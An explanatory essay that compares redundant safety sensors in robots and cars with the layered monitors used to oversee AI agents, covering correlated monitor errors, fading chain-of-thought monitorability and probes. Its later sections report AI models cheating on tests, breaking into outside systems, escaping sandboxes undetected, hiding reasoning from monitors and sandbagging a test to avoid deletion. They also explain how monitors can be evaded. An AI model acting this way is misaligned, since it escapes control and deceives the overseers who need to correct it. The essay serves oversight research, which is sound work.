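Agility Robotics, an American company, added this kind of controlled stop to its Digit humanoid in 2025. In its early deployments, Digit worked in areas that people stayed out of. Also in 2025, ISO experts were drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively balance.

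### When stopping is the safe choice

The table gives rough figures for how much damage each machine could do. The energies are for a car at 70 mph, a drone falling from 66 meters, a helicopter falling from 12 meters on Mars, a warehouse robot moving at 1.5 meters per second, and a humanoid tipping over, all calculated without air resistance.

| Machine | Mass | Energy | Who is at risk | Is stopping safe? |
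|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1,900 kg | 930 kJ | Occupants and other road users | Often, but not in a fast lane |
| Amazon MK30 | 38 kg | 24 kJ | People below | Only on the ground |
| Ingenuity | 1.8 kg | 0.08 kJ | Nobody | Only on the ground |
| Warehouse robot | 300 kg | 0.3 kJ | Workers nearby | Usually |
| Humanoid | 65 kg | 0.6 kJ | Workers nearby | Only if it stays balanced |

Weight was a strong reason to limit Ingenuity's sensors and a weaker one to remove the MK30's switches. If the two prongs weighed 100 grams together, they would have used about 4% of the drone's five-pound payload. A radar's weight is negligible for a car, so the reasons to remove it have to be money, engineering effort or false alarms.

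A lighter machine can also reduce the harm from a perception error that no sensor catches. DroneXL reports that rival delivery drones weigh between 10 and 40 pounds, compared with 83 for a fully loaded MK30, and that Zipline's drones carry a parachute. A parachute helps no matter why the motors stopped, even if the cause was a fault the drone's designers never considered.

How much authority each sensor gets should depend on whether stopping is safe. A warehouse robot can stop when any one sensor detects a person. A drone should cut its motors only when independent sensors all indicate that it has landed, because running the motors for a few extra seconds is much less dangerous than cutting them in the air. On a highway, a car that brakes hard for nothing may be hit from behind, and one that fails to brake may hit a stopped truck. Either error can kill, so a carmaker can't simply copy the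 warehouse rule.

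## What this suggests for AI systems watched by several monitors

Makers of factory robots keep a separate safety scanner partly because they can't easily show by testing that a learned navigation system is safe on its own. Developers of advanced AI models have a similar problem when they run the models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. They can't yet guarantee that the agents will behave as intended, so they use several oversight channels, or separate ways of checking what an AI system is doing.

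One of the most useful channels for monitoring a model is the reasoning it writes down as it works, but this reasoning is becoming less informative. Most of the questions about removing a radar also apply to losing this channel, although a model, unlike fog, can react to being watched.

### Five channels and what can blind them

In the usual monitoring arrangement, one AI model reviews another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* adds audits before release and investigations after incidents to this monitoring.

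| Channel | What it observes | What can blind it |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | The text a model produces while working on a task, called its chain of thought | The model reasons without writing, or its text leaves out what matters |
| Actions | Commands, file changes, messages | Harmful steps that resemble ordinary work |
| Internal activity | Numbers inside the network, which small classifiers called probes sort into categories | Behavior unlike the probe's training examples |
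| Tests before release | Behavior in staged situations | The model recognizes the test, or testers run out of time |
| Human audit | Transcripts, logs and test results | Too much material, or records that lack the evidence |

OpenAI uses most of these on its internal traffic. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

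These channels are less diverse than a camera and a radar. The reasoning, actions and internal activity all come from one network, so one round of retraining can change all three, whereas new camera software in a car does not change the radar's echoes. One AI reviewer may also read both the reasoning and the actions, so a gap in its knowledge can weaken both channels. Human auditors also depend on the other channels, since they mostly see what those channels recorded or flagged.

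Ordinary computer security adds some diversity to a set of monitors. UK AISI describes a test of hacking skills that a setup mistake had made impossible to pass. The model kept trying to cheat and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's test systems. This set off a security alert, which presumably did not depend on anyone interpreting the model's reasoning.

A monitor also has to be switched on. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during safety testing in July 2026. Davies and Bearman's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the activity if it had been running. Uber's test car in Tempe had a similar gap, because the company had turned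 off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

### What a second monitor adds

If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions and their errors are independent, 1% of harmful actions get past both, so the second monitor catches 90% of what the first misses. With an error correlation of 0.5, the formula for two car sensors gives a joint miss rate of 0.1² + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 5.5%, so the second monitor catches only 45% of what the first misses.

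A third monitor of the same kind helps even less. In the beta-binomial, a standard statistical model of shared errors, it lowers the joint miss rate from 5.5% to about 3.9%, compared with 0.1% for three independent monitors.

A weak but independent second monitor can be more useful than a strong one with the same blind spots as the first. If the first monitor missed 10% of harmful actions and the second independently missed half, both would miss only 5%. This is a good reason to keep crude checks such as network alarms and spending limits, even if an AI reviewer catches far more on its own.

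### Do AI models make the same mistakes?

Because the monitor is usually another AI model, its value depends on how often different models make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure for this called CAPA. Simple agreement would be misleading, because two independent models that are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions agree on 82% of them by chance. CAPA removes the chance agreement:

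CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 0 means two models agree only as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and 1 means they always agree. The measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives each answer. For two yes-or-no monitors with equal error rates, it equals the error correlation. If the two monitors that jointly miss 5.5% were wrong equally often on harmless actions, they would agree on 91% of cases. Independent monitors of the same accuracy would agree on 82%, so the score would be (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

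Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' answers to 8,707 difficult questions without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. Some of this correlation arises because good models resemble good judges, but correlations of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller Qwen model and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, even though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

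They also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with other developers' models in its group. More capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used a simpler measure in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They calculated how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong.

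| Source of answers | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Stanford's Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face data, coming from the same company raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture by about 8. Models that shared neither still showed most of the agreement, so a monitor from another company should help only somewhat. Kim and colleagues also found that pairs of accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after accounting for company and architecture.

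When a judge accepts any answer that matches its own, it accepts every wrong answer it shares with the model it is judging. Suppose the model gets 100 questions wrong, and the judge would get 50 of those wrong too. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time on those 50, the judge accepts 30 of the model's mistakes. If they matched at the chance rate of one in three, it would accept about 17.

Neither study tested monitors looking for misconduct. Kim's measure can't be converted into a joint miss rate, because it covers only cases where both models are wrong. Any errors in the answer keys would make models look more alike than they are, as mislabeled images do for vision networks. The models tested are much weaker than today's, so the trend may have changed. But given these results, a developer who claims that two AI monitors fail independently needs to show evidence.

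### Shared weaknesses in training methods

Monitors matter most when the training meant to make a model safe has failed. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines whether seven such methods share weaknesses.

Researchers compared seven AI safety methods against seven conditions that could defeat them, such as a model that learns early in training to pretend to be well behaved. The three methods that fit most easily into current practice were training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. All three were vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven methods could fail if a model behaved well in training but differently in new situations.

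Debate and representation engineering complemented each other well. In debate, AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, while representation engineering directly changes a network's internal activity. Dung and Mai judge that only one of the seven conditions clearly causes both to fail.

Dung and Mai base their comparison on reasoning rather than experiments, and they call it exploratory. Their table and text are inconsistent about whether one method is vulnerable to deception, and they don't cover monitoring. Their analysis is still useful for choosing monitors, because it suggests which failures a developer should expect several training methods to let through.

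### The fading of readable reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper by about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google and other organizations, warns that models' reasoning might not stay readable, for several reasons. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of human text, could make the reasoning less like ordinary language. Rewarding final answers that look good could also change the reasoning, because much of the same network produces both.

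In March 2026, OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor. In September it released GPT-6 Astra and reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the model's reasoning.

UK AISI published its own measurements in December. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 gives the main figures in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any reasoning, Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about 6 minutes.

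*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside estimate, gives a similar but less certain figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had predicted, from data through April 2026, that models would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

UK AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Forkast reports that when OpenAI prompted Astra to evade oversight, a monitor that saw only the reasoning caught less than 11% of misconduct, compared with nearly 100% for the previous model.

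These results come mostly from tests in which researchers told the model to hide something, so they show its ability to hide things rather than how often it does so. OpenAI adds that Astra breaks security and safety restrictions less often than its predecessor, and that OpenAI has seen no sign of secret codes in the model's reasoning. A model that misbehaves less often but is harder to catch could be safer or more dangerous overall, depending on how serious the remaining misconduct is.

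Monitoring a model's actions has also become less effective. In UK AISI's least protected simulated sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without alerting a monitor that had access only to its actions in 45% of the attempts it carried out. Earlier models did so in less than 15%. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

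Two channels that rely on different evidence got worse in the same year, probably in part because more capable models need less written reasoning and act more skillfully. The published figures come from different models and tests, so they can't show how often both channels would miss the same misconduct.

Tesla chose when to stop fitting radar, but the reasoning channel is fading as a side effect of making models better. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a 2026 OpenAI study by Wang, Low and colleagues, found that models reason better without writing when initial training makes them better at predicting text. Some architecture changes have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its reasoning reveals. Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect stand-ins for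 monitorability, but conclude that reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

Developers may be able to slow the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's eventual answer. This training made reasoning easier to monitor in all three research models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less useful. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the method would work on a model like Astra or that developers would accept any loss of performance.

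### How to tell that a channel has gone blind

A drop in alerts could mean either that the model is behaving better or that the monitor is catching less of its misconduct. Testers can tell which by planting misconduct and counting how much of it each monitor catches.

They can then run the same kind of ablation as a carmaker testing a car without radar. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has measured how much misconduct monitors miss with and without access to the model's reasoning. Suppose a monitor catches 70 of 100 planted cases from the actions alone and 88 when it also sees the reasoning. The reasoning then adds 18 cases. If the figures for the next model are 70 and 71, its reasoning barely helps the monitor catch that kind of misconduct, even if the text still looks readable.

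Other measures could give earlier warning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. These scores should reveal empty or garbled text, much as software can recognize mud on a camera lens. But they don't measure whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning, so they could miss fluent text that omits the real motive, just as a camera in fog may show what looks like an empty road.

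Developers can also track how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. If planning a certain kind of misconduct would take a person 20 minutes, a model that can solve only 6-minute math problems this way probably has to write down some of the plan, but one that can solve 40-minute problems may not. Math ability is only a rough guide to the ability to plan misconduct, so this comparison should prompt further tests, not replace them.

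The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asks all leading developers to publish how this ability relates to how well their models predict text. Before the later stages of training, a developer already knows how well a new model predicts text, so it could use this relationship to tell in advance whether the model will need other monitors.

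Davies and Bearman combine several of these measures into five conditions. The model must need written reasoning for difficult work, the text must be readable, the text must match what the network did, the monitor must catch harmful behavior, and the monitor must do better with the reasoning than with actions alone. They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published some of the relevant indicators, but none had published all five. Each indicator had been reported by at least one of the companies, so publishing the full set seems feasible.

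Any of these measures can come too late. If a developer checks its monitors only after release, thousands of agents may already be at work with a monitor that can't detect the problems it is meant to catch.

### Replacing the channel and settling disagreements

Tomek Korbak, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in September that monitoring the reasoning "has no good substitute now", according to The Stack. Probes are an obvious candidate for a substitute, since they use internal activity that never appears in the text. UK AISI recommends investing in newer oversight techniques as fallbacks while trying to preserve existing ones.

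A probe still needs training examples with correct labels. If the labels come from a monitor that reads the reasoning, the probe may learn to miss whatever that monitor missed. Labels from planted misconduct or investigated incidents partly avoid this problem. Developers also have a reason to collect examples soon, while the reasoning still helps them find misconduct. Tesla similarly used radar to label training data for the camera system that replaced it. Developers would have to recheck the probe on each new model, because a new network can represent the same behavior differently.

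Developers also need a rule for cases where monitors disagree. Suppose an action looks suspicious enough to have a 10% chance of being harmful, but the reasoning monitor flags nothing. If that monitor catches 95% of harmful cases and never raises a false alarm, the absence of a flag lowers the chance to about 0.6%. If it catches only 11%, as it did when OpenAI prompted Astra to evade oversight, the chance is still 9%. An admission of wrongdoing in the reasoning remains strong evidence, but innocent-looking reasoning from a model prompted to evade oversight should hardly count in its favor.

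How the monitors are combined also matters. A developer can save money by having a cheap monitor scan everything and a more expensive one examine only what the first flags, but then both have to flag misconduct for it to be caught. If each independently misses 10% of misconduct, the pair misses 19%, compared with 1% when both scan everything and a flag from either is enough. OpenAI also audits samples of its internal traffic, which can reveal misconduct that a first monitor missed.

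As with robots and cars, how much authority each monitor gets should depend on how much harm stopping could do. Pausing an agent that is writing software usually wastes only time, so any one monitor can reasonably be allowed to do it, but stopping an agent halfway through repairing a power grid's software could do harm. In either case, an alert is useful only if someone acts on it, just as a radar echo is useful only if the software doesn't discard it.

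### Fog does not know that it is being watched

Unlike fog on a road, an AI model may act differently when it recognizes a test. 凤凰网科技 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching.

Some models have also changed their behavior because of such beliefs. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a 2025 test in which OpenAI's o3 model found a note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers to a chemistry test, then deliberately failed it. Considering whether it is being tested does not always change a model's behavior, but it makes good results harder to interpret. It also creates a common cause of failure, because a model that behaves well whenever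 it suspects a test can mislead testers, probes trained on those tests and human auditors at once.

The average rate at which two monitors both miss a harmful action can understate the risk from a model that chooses its actions. If 1% of possible harmful actions would escape both monitors, they would catch a model that picked a harmful action at random 99% of the time. A model that knew which actions would escape could choose one of those every time. Road hazards aren't selected to exploit a camera's blind spots, so an average miss rate is more useful for a car than for a monitor facing a capable model that is trying to evade it.

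Monitoring can also change later models. If developers train a model to avoid reasoning that sets off the monitor, it may learn to hide the reasoning instead of abandoning the behavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that the same pressure can build up gradually if developers repeatedly use the monitor to find and fix faults in training. Carmakers can repeatedly use radar to correct their cameras without this problem, because the corrections don't affect the fog the cameras have to see through.

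Crash rates for cars are hard to interpret, but companies can count crashes and miles. There is no comparable record of serious misconduct by AI agents, and even if there were, successful deceptions might never appear in it. UK AISI ran one of its monitors on examples of cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how much the monitor missed, and therefore treats its counts of cheating as minimums. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that the effectiveness and limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood.

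AI developers can measure the correlation between their monitors' errors more easily than carmakers can for their sensors. When two car sensors each miss one hazard in 10,000, measuring the correlation takes an impractical amount of testing. Today's AI monitors miss far more, so a much smaller test is informative. For example, two monitors that each miss 10% of 200 planted cases of misconduct should have about two misses in common if their errors are independent and 11 if the correlation is 0.5. A developer could run that test before each release. The result would apply only to misconduct like the planted cases, and only if the model behaved during the test as it would in ordinary use.

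### The case for fewer, better monitors

Every monitor uses computing time, slows the agent down and raises false alarms. Suppose one agent session in 100,000 contains serious misconduct, and a monitor catches 90% of those sessions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Over a million sessions, the monitor would catch nine of the ten that contain misconduct and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

A second monitor with the same error rates that could raise an alarm on its own would add about 9,900 false alarms, if they were independent of the first monitor's. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take another 825 hours. On average, it would catch 0.9 more bad sessions if the two monitors' misses were independent, but only 0.45 if their correlation were 0.5. Human time is already short. Axios reports that the pace of development and the cost of computing are straining the researchers who test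 models before release.

Halving the first monitor's miss rate instead would catch 0.5 more bad sessions without adding false alarms. By this measure, improving one monitor is better than adding another like it whenever their error correlation is above about 0.44. A single monitor that sees everything can also detect combinations that separate ones would miss. For example, opening a file of passwords and sending a message to an outside address may each be routine, but an agent that does both without mentioning either in its reasoning deserves attention.

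The comparison assumes that the better monitor stays good. If a new model learns to reason without writing its reasoning down, a developer that spent its whole budget on reading that reasoning may lose most of its protection in one release. A cheap probe or network alarm that rarely flags harmless work would add little work for reviewers and might still catch something, so developers should first cut monitors that rely on the same evidence and make the same mistakes.
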